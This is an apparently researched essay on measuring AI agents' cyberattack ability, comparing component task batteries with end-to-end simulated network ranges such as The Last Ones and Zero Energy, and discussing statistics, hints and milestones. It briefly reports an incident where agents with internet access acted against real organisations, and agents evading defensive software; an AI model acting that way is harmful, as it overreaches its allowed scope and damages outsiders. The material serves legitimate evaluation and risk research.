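The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the success rates of its steps. The researchers broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and kept only the steps where failure would make the whole attack fail. They took the success rates without AI from historical data and expert reviewers. Experts then estimated how a model with a given benchmark score would change each rate, assuming the attacker had completed the previous step. Each estimate included a best guess and a range, and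 a simulation combined the ranges into a distribution of possible damage.

Errors in these estimates multiply too. If an expert estimates a 60% chance of success at each of five steps when the true chance is 50%, the calculated chance of completing the attack will be 8% instead of 3%.

In the models, expected damage for seven of the nine types of attack was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The benchmarks are a weakness of these estimates. The researchers used either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws, for every step they estimated, because they had no suitable benchmark for skills such as deceiving employees. Cybench has since lost most of its value as an indicator because, according to Irregular, the best AI models now solve practically all of it. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

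### How well calibrated the estimates are

Estimates are well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Nobody has been able to check this for the risk models. Murray and colleagues instead checked whether the nine experts who estimated one of the attacks, ransomware against small companies, gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. The researchers point out that all nine experts could still be far from the truth.

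Modeling nine attacks requires thousands of estimates, so the researchers got most of them from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security experts. For the ransomware attack, which human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' estimates for individual steps were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Most of that disagreement therefore came from the number of attackers and the damage they would do, which no test of an AI's skills can measure.

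*Scalable Delphi* (2026) found much better calibration, but on an easier question. It hid individual results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked panels of simulated experts to predict them from the remaining results. For the two frontier models it tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can predict one benchmark score from others like it. However, the experiment didn't include some features of a real attack, such as the need to complete every step.

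Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, notes that AI risk models have no such record and that researchers haven't agreed on what to use instead. The models are meant to help people act before attacks happen, so waiting for enough attacks to check them would defeat their purpose. The success rates without AI are easier to defend than the changes attributed to AI, because they draw on years of recorded incidents. The estimates of those changes rest on the judgement of people who, in the pilot study, could not agree on whether solving the puzzles meant being able to do the work.

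## The case that only a test of the whole settles the question

One way to settle the experts' disagreement is to have the agent attempt the whole intrusion. An argument from component tests needs assumptions about whether the list of steps is complete, how fast errors accumulate and how well the agent joins one step to the next. If the agent completes all six steps in one continuous run, nobody needs those assumptions, because the run included everything they cover.

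As with component tests, a failure is much less conclusive than a success, because better software or more computing might have changed the result.

A test of the whole is also nearly always a simulation. Evaluators test computer attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent can safely run a multi-step attack. A range can leave out parts of a real network, so a sceptic about component tests can raise similar doubts about ranges.

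### Simulations and batteries compared

An evaluator with limited time can run a battery of many component tasks or a few simulations of the whole.

| | Battery of component tasks | End-to-end simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each task is fairly quick to build | Months to build, then tens or hundreds of dollars per run |
| Sample size | Dozens of tasks, several attempts at each | One or two networks, often ten runs on each |
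| Coverage | Many techniques, few of the joins between them | The joins and techniques that one network requires |
| Diagnostic value | Shows which skills are weak | Shows where a run stopped, but often not why |
| Realism | Clear goals and prepared states | Longer and messier, but often without defenders |
| Safety | Short runs, easier to supervise | Long autonomous attacks that need strong containment |

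Most of the extra cost of an end-to-end test comes from building the simulation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Running an attack is much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full run on an older range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 reliably solved at $15.17 each. At those prices, ten runs on the range would cost about $850 and 70 narrow tasks about $1,060.

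A simulation can leave an evaluator unsure how well an agent would handle the parts of an attack it never reached. AISI's Cooling Tower range is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with control systems. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of the range. A component task that started from a prepared state, next to the control system, would have tested skill with control systems directly.

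Component tasks aren't always safer to run than end-to-end tests. AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes 122 runs of a single security challenge with internet access. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI later ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protects outsiders but also prevents agents from using routes such as buying a stolen password.

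### A range with 32 steps

AISI built a range called The Last Ones because even expert-level capture-the-flag challenges test skills in isolation. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The agent has to survey the network, move through it and take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so even this test of the whole doesn't cover gaining that access.

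AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and counts how many the agent completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent learns whether it has finished the whole attack but gets no feedback on partial progress. The step count lets evaluators compare models that never finish, but some steps are much harder than others, so an agent at step 16 may have done far less than half the work.

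Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's plot of the average number of steps against tokens used, models were still making progress as they approached the limit, so a low score may mean that the model ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain more from large budgets, so a comparison at a small budget can hide much of a new model's advantage.

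Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs made up 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

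In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

### What ten runs can show

If a model has a chance p of finishing each run, and the runs are independent, then:

chance of no successes in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a row of failures, an evaluator can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

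upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, the limit is about 26%, so Opus 4.6 could have had a one in four chance of finishing The Last Ones and still failed all ten times. When a test has both successes and failures, the usual method gives a lower and an upper limit. With 3 successes in 10, these are about 7% and 65%. A model with a success rate below 7% would succeed three or more times in fewer than 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a rate above 65% would succeed three or fewer times just as rarely.

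| Result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | Up to 26% (one-sided 95% limit) |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 0 in 100 | Up to 3% (one-sided 95% limit) |
| 12 in 12 | At least 78% (one-sided 95% limit) |

These limits are wide enough that some of the apparent progress may be due to chance. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes between them would appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for it.

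More runs would help. To show that a model's success rate was below 1%, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $25,000 at $85 per run. A large developer or a government could afford that, but the result would apply to only one network, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how the model performs on many.

The average success rate across networks depends on how much networks differ, as well as on luck within each run. If an evaluator makes r runs on each of m networks, then:

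(typical error)² = (spread between networks)² ÷ m + average of p(1 − p) ÷ (m × r)

Suppose a model's success rate averages 50% across company networks, and its rate on any one network typically differs from that average by 30 percentage points. Estimating the average from ten runs on one network gives a typical error of 33 points. A thousand runs on that network reduce the error only to 30 points, whereas one run on each of ten networks reduces it to 16. An evaluator who wants to know about companies in general should therefore build more test networks before adding runs on existing ones, even though building is the expensive part.

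A battery has a similar problem. Five attempts at the same puzzle are not five independent pieces of evidence about a skill, because an agent that solves or fails a puzzle once will usually do the same on the next attempt. But a battery of 70 puzzles samples far more situations than two ranges do.

### Puzzle scores beside range scores

The models that did best on AISI's hardest puzzles also did best on The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores on expert-level tasks:

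| Model | Expert-level tasks | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in May |

In AISI's April post, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. Neither the puzzle scores nor the range results clearly separate those two models, but both place them above GPT-5.4. An evaluator with only the puzzle scores would have identified the right models to worry about, but would not have known that they could finish the attack.

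The gap is larger on the longest narrow tasks. AISI had six that would take a human expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. But it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The range is longer, at 20 hours, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the failure rate per hour of task length were constant, a model that succeeds at 30% of 20-hour tasks should succeed at about 55% of ten-hour tasks, far below what GPT-5.5 achieved.

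GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but reached only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. The narrow tasks alone would have made both models look closer to the leading ones than they were at carrying out a whole attack. However, AISI treats its range results as the weaker evidence because it had so few ranges.

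Irregular tested two OpenAI models on both kinds of task. The scores in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* show small gains on most of the single tasks and a large one on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
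| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

This is good evidence that a battery can miss an important change. Success on whole scenarios more than doubled, while evasion, the weakest component skill, barely changed. But the differences on single tasks may be small because those tasks had become easy, and a model can't score above 100%. Irregular also has a harder set, FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Hard enough tasks with a single objective can therefore show a large increase in ability without simulating a company's whole network.

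### From half an attack to every attempt

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, concluded that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out long attack sequences on their own. AISI's results for that month's models support this, since Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on average. The conclusion was harder to defend by May, when the best model had finished 6 of 10 attacks. Models could still be called unreliable, but they could plainly complete long sequences some of the time.

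In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported success on a much harder network. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office staff, administrators and researchers. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak path for models to find, but this one did not. The agent had no login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

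GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The agents tested their own hypotheses about how the systems worked and built or repaired the tools they needed, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

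Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, so the February conclusion no longer holds for attacks on undefended networks of this kind. High scores on single tasks can also be a poor predictor of success on a particular end-to-end test. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% of Irregular's tasks on attacking networks and 85% of those on exploiting flaws, but never completed Zero Energy.

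The result depended on a generous budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). With a limit of 50 million tokens, about half the successful runs or more would have counted as failures, and an evaluator might have called the agent unreliable even though it always succeeds with the larger budget.

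A misconfigured router also made the test less complete than AISI intended. It let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the network's outer edge, so they effectively started with the first part of the attack already done. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Future versions of the range will test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

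### Breaking in and spreading

We learn more from the range results about what agents do inside a network than about how they get in. *AgentCyberRange*, which researchers at Fudan University published in June 2026, tests both stages. It has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications to test breaking in, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines to test spreading inside a network.

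GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the tasks on breaking in and 31.7% of those on spreading. More concrete hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. For web applications, the hints could identify which pages had flaws and of what type. Inside a network, they could include a map and known flaws to try. Success at breaking in roughly doubled with hints, so much of the difficulty lay in finding where to attack. But the agent still failed about two-thirds of these tasks, so that wasn't the only obstacle.

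The web score is the share of all the planted and known flaws that the agent exploited, but an intruder may need only one. The agents also found flaws that the researchers hadn't put in the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. The scores therefore don't show that breaking in is twice as hard as spreading, and it would be wrong to multiply 16.1% by 31.7% to get a 5% chance of a complete intrusion.

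The AgentCyberRange paper describes its benchmark as preserving the end-to-end structure of an attack, but the benchmark scores the two stages, breaking in and spreading, separately. An agent can do well at both without ever using its own break-in to start spreading. The benchmark is therefore closer to two large, multi-step component tests than to a single test of the whole.

GPT-5.5's low scores on AgentCyberRange are compatible with its complete attacks on The Last Ones. AISI planted a route through The Last Ones, and the agent started inside the network. AgentCyberRange required agents to search for hidden pages in real applications, and its internal networks included machines with no exploitable flaws. Whether a model of this strength can carry out a whole attack depends on which attack the evaluator built.

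### Few ranges and no defenders

A range with a planted route is guaranteed to have a solution, as a capture-the-flag challenge is, so persistence is more useful there than against a real company. This objection largely doesn't apply to Zero Energy, because its makers did not know of a route in advance and the agents found their own.

The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation. AISI acknowledged in its April post that The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond.

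This matters because GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack. A 15.4-hour attack would escape about 45% of the time, but a 42.6-hour attack only about 11% of the time. Both models got perfect scores, so the scores don't reflect this difference. A faster agent would have an advantage against defences that make no difference in the test.

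AgentCyberRange gives some idea of how agents behave against defenses. Some of its networks contain defensive software and honeypots, decoy machines that alert defenders when attacked. Agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past the defensive software. They also set off honeypots and left warning signs that a security team could have followed. The agents used mid-2026 models, so the results can't show how well the Astra models would avoid detection.

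The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings on the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since better software or a larger budget could improve the results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because a good security team could reduce the rate below anything AISI measured.

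Real networks can also be easier targets than Zero Energy, which was small and had no old, forgotten systems, real users to deceive or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported his warning that the test did not show that AI could reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Both judgements fit the evidence because organisations vary so much in how well they defend themselves.

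Evaluators could make ranges more realistic by adding defenders, varying the networks and fixing the starting positions, but each improvement would take time to build while models continued to improve. Zero Energy stopped being a useful test the first time it was run. The incidents in which agents attacked real organisations provide evidence without any of these simplifications, but they are not controlled tests.

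### Why biology has no equivalent test

A simulated network can run the same operating systems and security software as a real one, so an exploit that works in the simulation has a good chance of working outside it. Evaluators can also erase the network afterwards and start again. They have neither advantage with biological weapons. No computer model can reliably show whether a novice's laboratory work would produce a dangerous pathogen. The only direct way to find out is to do the work, and if it succeeded, it would create the danger that the evaluators wanted to prevent.

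Evaluators therefore rely on partial substitutes. Questions and written laboratory protocols test knowledge and planning, but not laboratory skill. Volunteers can also do practical work with harmless organisms, as novices did in one randomised trial. This tests manual skill and the ability to correct mistakes, but not obtaining restricted materials, hiding the work from the authorities or anything after the laboratory stage.

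An evaluator could combine these substitutes by running one exercise on planning, another on buying harmless materials and a third in the laboratory. These would still be component tests, each starting from conditions the evaluator had prepared. They could show that a group was weak at one stage, but not what would happen when the group had to use its own flawed plan in the laboratory months later.

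If only a test of the whole can settle the question, it will stay unsettled for biological weapons. Partial evidence still has some value, since a group that repeatedly fails at harmless versions of the work is less worrying than one that succeeds. A developer still has to decide whether to release its model, and how much risk to accept, using tests that stop well short of the harm.

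## Whether agents fail at the steps or between them

An end-to-end test can show that an agent failed without showing where. An agent that fails to retrieve customer records, for example, may have been unable to find a security flaw, or it may have found one quickly and then used up its whole budget on a machine that didn't lead to the records. Evaluators try to tell such cases apart by giving credit for milestones, starting runs from prepared states, or offering the agent a hint.

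| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for milestones | How far the agent got | Why it stopped, and whether it could have done the later steps |
| Run from a prepared state | Whether the agent can do the later steps from that start | Whether it would have arrived there, and in as good a position |
| Run with a hint | Whether the later steps were within reach | Whether it would have passed the obstacle without help |

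Suppose an agent stops at step 2 in every run. Those runs don't show whether it can do step 5, because it never attempted it. If a hint about the flaw gets the agent past step 2 and it goes on to copy the records, then it could do steps 3 to 6. If it stops at step 4 instead, there is a second obstacle that the failures at step 2 had hidden.

### Guided runs in Cybench

Guiding security agents through a challenge goes back to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges discussed earlier. *Cybench* divided challenges into a series of questions. The agent received only the goal in an unguided run, but received the questions one at a time in a guided run. The early questions asked for intermediate findings, such as which file contained a flaw, and the last asked for the hidden string.

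| Model | Solved without questions | Solved with questions | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Across all eight models in the study, guidance raised the number of solved challenges only from 31 to 35 out of 320. This suggests that the models of 2024 failed mostly because they couldn't do the steps, not because they lacked direction. The hardest challenge had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. Its questions told the models what type of attack to use, but none of them could carry it out.

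The comparison is not quite fair, though, because an unguided agent had 15 turns to use as it liked, while a guided one had five per question. The guided agent often had more turns in total but fewer for the hardest part, which may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer challenge with guidance.

Researchers can no longer learn much about the best models from guided runs on Cybench, because those models hardly ever fail. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench challenges, and the model succeeded on every attempt.

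### A hint tested against a placebo

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, used milestones to find where security agents failed, then used hints to test their explanation for the failures. In their main task, the agent had to find a configuration file on a small simulated network, read a value in it, and carry out 2, 8 or 20 further actions before using the value to get the final result. The task was meant to test whether an agent can retain information it learned earlier, one of the integration skills.

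Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 of its runs, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only five of 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never read the value it needed to remember. It succeeded in five of the six runs where it did read the value, so poor memory can explain at most one failure.

The researchers' first hint, which reminded the agent of the value shortly before the agent needed it, came too late in the task to help. They tested it on five pairs of runs, each with one hinted run and one control run on the same network. Both runs got far enough to receive their messages in only two pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded. The experiment showed almost nothing about whether a reminder helps.

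Transcripts of the failed runs suggested a different obstacle. The agent kept trying to log in through SSH, a service for controlling a computer remotely, when it should have been searching the network's web services. So the researchers wrote a second hint that identified the web services and the SSH service, without revealing the file, the value or any password.

They tested this hint on 92 new networks, with three runs on each. One run received the hint after its second command, one received a placebo (a message of the same length with no useful information), and one received no message. Five placebo runs crashed for technical reasons, which left 87 complete pairs. In those pairs, Flash read the value in 95.4% of the runs with the hint and 65.5% of the runs with the placebo.

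The two runs in a pair had different outcomes on 32 networks, and the hinted run succeeded on 29 of them. If the hint had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400,000 experiments. The result holds regardless of how the five crashed runs would have ended.

Flash finished the task in 97.6% of the valid runs in which it read the value. With the hint, it also reached the value on 29 networks where the placebo run had not, and it finished 86 of the 88 hinted runs in which it read the value. The high completion rate was therefore not limited to easy networks where Flash could reach the value without the hint. Flash could clearly do the later steps, including retaining the value through eight intermediate actions.

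It is less clear whether Flash originally failed at a step or between steps. It may not have known which service was which, or it may have been unable to give up on an approach that wasn't working. The hint would have helped with either problem.

### The same hint with a newer model

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same networks and messages, and this time the hint did harm.

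| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value, with hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Read the value, with placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Finished, with hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Finished, with placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished, of all runs that read the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |

In 20 of the 91 usable pairs, only one of the two runs got through at the value. It was the placebo run in 19 of those 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. The difference in how many runs finished is weaker evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

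With the placebo, the newer model almost always read the value but finished less often than the older one. The newer model would therefore have ranked higher if evaluators gave credit for reading the value, but lower if they looked only at final results.

The experiment doesn't show why the hint made results worse or what went wrong after the newer model read the value. One possible cause is the agent program, which the researchers deliberately left unchanged, including its limit of 1,024 tokens per response and its rule that ended a run after 12 protocol errors in a row. If those settings didn't suit the newer model, some of its failures would reflect poor elicitation. Whatever the cause, a diagnosis made on one model can be wrong for its successor, even on the same task.

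### Deeper into a network

Most of the evidence so far comes from small tasks. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built RangeBench, a set of 1,148 simulated company networks. Each network contains a chain of three vulnerable machines, and an agent can reach the second only from the first and the third only from the second. The set has 287 different chains, each in networks of four sizes.

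Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did best of the four models tested. It took over the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna did worst, taking over the first machine in 44.3% of runs and all three in 23.5%. Of the runs that took over the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to take over all three, depending on the model.

Jiang and colleagues call this fall in success with depth a "sustained-compromise gap", but it doesn't show that agents have trouble joining the steps. If Kimi-K3 had an independent 73.8% chance at each machine, it would take all three only 40% of the time. It did so considerably more often, because after taking one machine it had about an 87% chance of taking the next. The later machines may have been easier, or the runs that got past the first may have been on easier chains. The researchers acknowledge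 that separating the difficulty of the later attacks from the difficulty of keeping track of the operation would require runs from a standard foothold inside the network. They did not run such tests, which would start the agent from a prepared state.

The researchers varied how much they told the agent. With only a starting address and a goal, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the chains. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%. When the researchers also told it which services to target, which known flaw each had and any passwords it needed, success rose to 55.7%. The other three models showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues put a cautious margin of about eight percentage points on scores like these, so the last increase is too large to be chance.

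The researchers also published a breakdown of Kimi-K3's runs, which shows where the information helped:

| What Kimi-K3 knew | Took the first machine | Took all three, of runs that took the first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting address and goal | 46% | 33% |
| The same, plus a map | 53% | 38% |
| The same, plus services, flaws and passwords | 74% | 76% |

Supplying flaws and passwords helped Kimi-K3 mostly after the first machine. The model may have been bad at finding flaws from inside a network, which is a failure at a step, or at collecting passwords on one machine and using them on the next, which is a failure between steps. The results can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers supplied flaws and passwords together. The flaws were also public, so naming one may have reminded the model of something it had seen in training.

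The way the team built the networks provides better evidence of failure between steps. An agent had already carried out each attack successfully when it was tested separately, and the team had written instructions from those successes. But in one sample of 190 networks that passed all the technical checks, an agent with these instructions completed the full chain on its first attempt in only 89.

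The researchers attributed 24 of the 101 failures to the networks, where attacks that worked separately did not work in combination, and the other 77 to the agent. Of those 77 attacks, 14 succeeded when the agent had another 100 turns without advice, and 31 succeeded when it retried with a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. In many cases the agent could do the work once it was told its mistake, so some of the failures came from its inability to find its own errors.

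### The mistake behind a missed milestone

A run often goes wrong well before it stops, so the milestone record may show a failure at step 3 when the agent made the mistake in step 1. Finding the original mistake requires reading the transcript.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 transcripts of agents doing software engineering, computer work and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

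Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier mistakes. The mistakes that started a failure were more often errors of reasoning and planning. This fits the view that agents fail between steps, although an agent can also reason badly within a step. The finding depends on how a language model sorted the mistakes into causes and consequences, and a second model agreed with it only moderately (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

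Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because failed tests and error messages exposed them. Agents doing computer work more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

Evaluators can't yet rely on a general-purpose model for this work. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-work runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model that did better. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at a set of computer tasks, the agents' success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The agents were therefore already solving some tasks that they would often have failed with only one attempt.

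According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents break down in a region that depends on both the model and the type of task. Within that region, success falls sharply, and correctable errors give way to ones that derail the whole run. A diagnosis from short tasks may therefore not apply to long ones.

### How milestones and hints mislead

Milestones can penalise an agent for taking a route that the evaluator didn't expect. Højmark and colleagues found agents reaching correct answers without passing the planned stages. In another of Shao and colleagues' tasks, one approach gave an unclear result, and the researchers wanted to see whether agents would try it again. None of the 20 runs reached the milestone for a second unclear result, because the agents switched to another approach, but 18 completed the task. Evaluators can reduce this problem by crediting results that every route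 must produce, such as control of a particular machine, instead of the method.

A model can also fail at a task by one route when it could succeed by another. Anthropic gave models a collection of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working exploit, with half marks for partial control. When Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score went up. After reading some transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised these two flaws as the best but couldn't exploit them. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly.

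Hints can give away the hard part of a task. In one guided Cybench run, GPT-4o failed to say which file contained a flaw, but the next question named the file. GPT-4o answered that question and the rest correctly, so it scored four out of five and counted as having solved the challenge with guidance. It could exploit the flaw once told where to look, but an intruder without that help would have been stuck at the second question.

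Some prompts avoid this by giving no information about the task. In one version of ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, the software around the model sends it a warning when its budget is running out and a prompt to continue if it stops too early. Anthropic ran its models with and without these reminders. Comparing the two can show whether a model is managing its budget badly.

Partial credit can also make a model seem closer to success than it is. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes Cybench results as the share of subtasks solved. By that measure, o1-preview was the best of the original eight models, at 46.8%, but it solved only 10% of the challenges. As with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, the subtasks it missed could be far harder than the ones it completed.

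The same caution applies to a test in which outside evaluators asked an early version of Mythos Preview to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. Mythos Preview found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but did not complete the task. Anthropic attributes this partly to the model judging its own ideas poorly and testing them too little, and partly to a shortage of time. If time was the main problem, a longer run might have been enough, but if it was judgement, the model could have been far from finishing despite having found four of the five insights.

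## What human training and engineering show about parts and wholes

Long before anyone tested an AI agent, psychologists studied whether people learn a complex skill better by practising its parts, and engineers studied whether a machine would work if all its components had passed their own tests. Both fields have found conditions under which success on the parts poorly predicts success on the whole, though their questions differ somewhat from an evaluator's.

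### Practising the parts

Part-task training means practising pieces of a skill separately before putting them together. Roessingh, Kappers and Koenderink (2002) describe it as one of the most common ways of teaching complex skills. In 1985, Wightman and Lintern distinguished three ways of dividing the work:

- Segmentation splits a task into stages that follow one another, such as the approach and the touchdown when landing an aircraft.
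- Fractionation separates things that a person normally does at the same time, such as controlling an aircraft's pitch and its roll.
- Simplification keeps the whole task but makes it easier, for example by removing the crosswind.

Tests of AI agents use all three. A test of one step in an intrusion is a segment. A test of evading detection is a fraction, because a real intruder has to stay hidden while doing everything else. A cyber range without defenders is a simplified version of the whole.

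Naylor and Briggs proposed in 1963 that the value of practising parts of a task separately depends on how hard each part is and how closely the parts are related. As the parts get harder, practising them separately becomes more useful if they are only loosely related, but practising the whole task becomes more important if they are tightly related.

Later research supports a similar distinction. *Effectiveness of Part-Task Training and Increasing-Difficulty Training Strategies* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2013) combined 37 studies of how well training carried over to the full task. Some of these studies divided the task into parts, and others made it easier at first. When the parts had to be done at the same time, people who had practised them separately generally did worse at the full task than people who had practised it whole. This disadvantage did not appear when the parts came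 one after another.

The usual explanation is time-sharing skill, the ability to manage several tasks at once. A pilot has to know how long it is safe to look away from one instrument, and what to neglect when two things need attention. Nobody can practise this on one task alone, because nothing else competes for attention. An agent could likewise pass separate tests of exploiting flaws and staying hidden without being able to do both at once.

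Even so, good part-task training can work for tasks with simultaneous demands. In the 1980s, psychologists at the University of Illinois built a video game called Space Fortress to compare training methods. Players steered a ship that kept drifting, attacked a fortress, told friendly mines from hostile ones and watched for bonuses. Frederiksen and White (1989) analysed what good players did and designed a series of drills that gradually combined the parts. People who trained with the drills later outscored people who had spent their time playing the whole game.

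Fabiani and colleagues (1989) then compared the drills with a method in which people always played the whole game but concentrated on a different part each time. The drills led to higher scores when people played the game by itself, but those who had always played the whole game coped better when they had to do a second task alongside it.

### From training to prediction

These studies all measure what people gain from practice, but an evaluator wants to predict what a fixed agent will do. Scores on the parts of a task could be an excellent way to identify who can already do the whole task, even if practising the parts is a poor way to learn it. For example, being able to play each hand's music separately is not enough to make someone a good pianist, though good pianists can do it.

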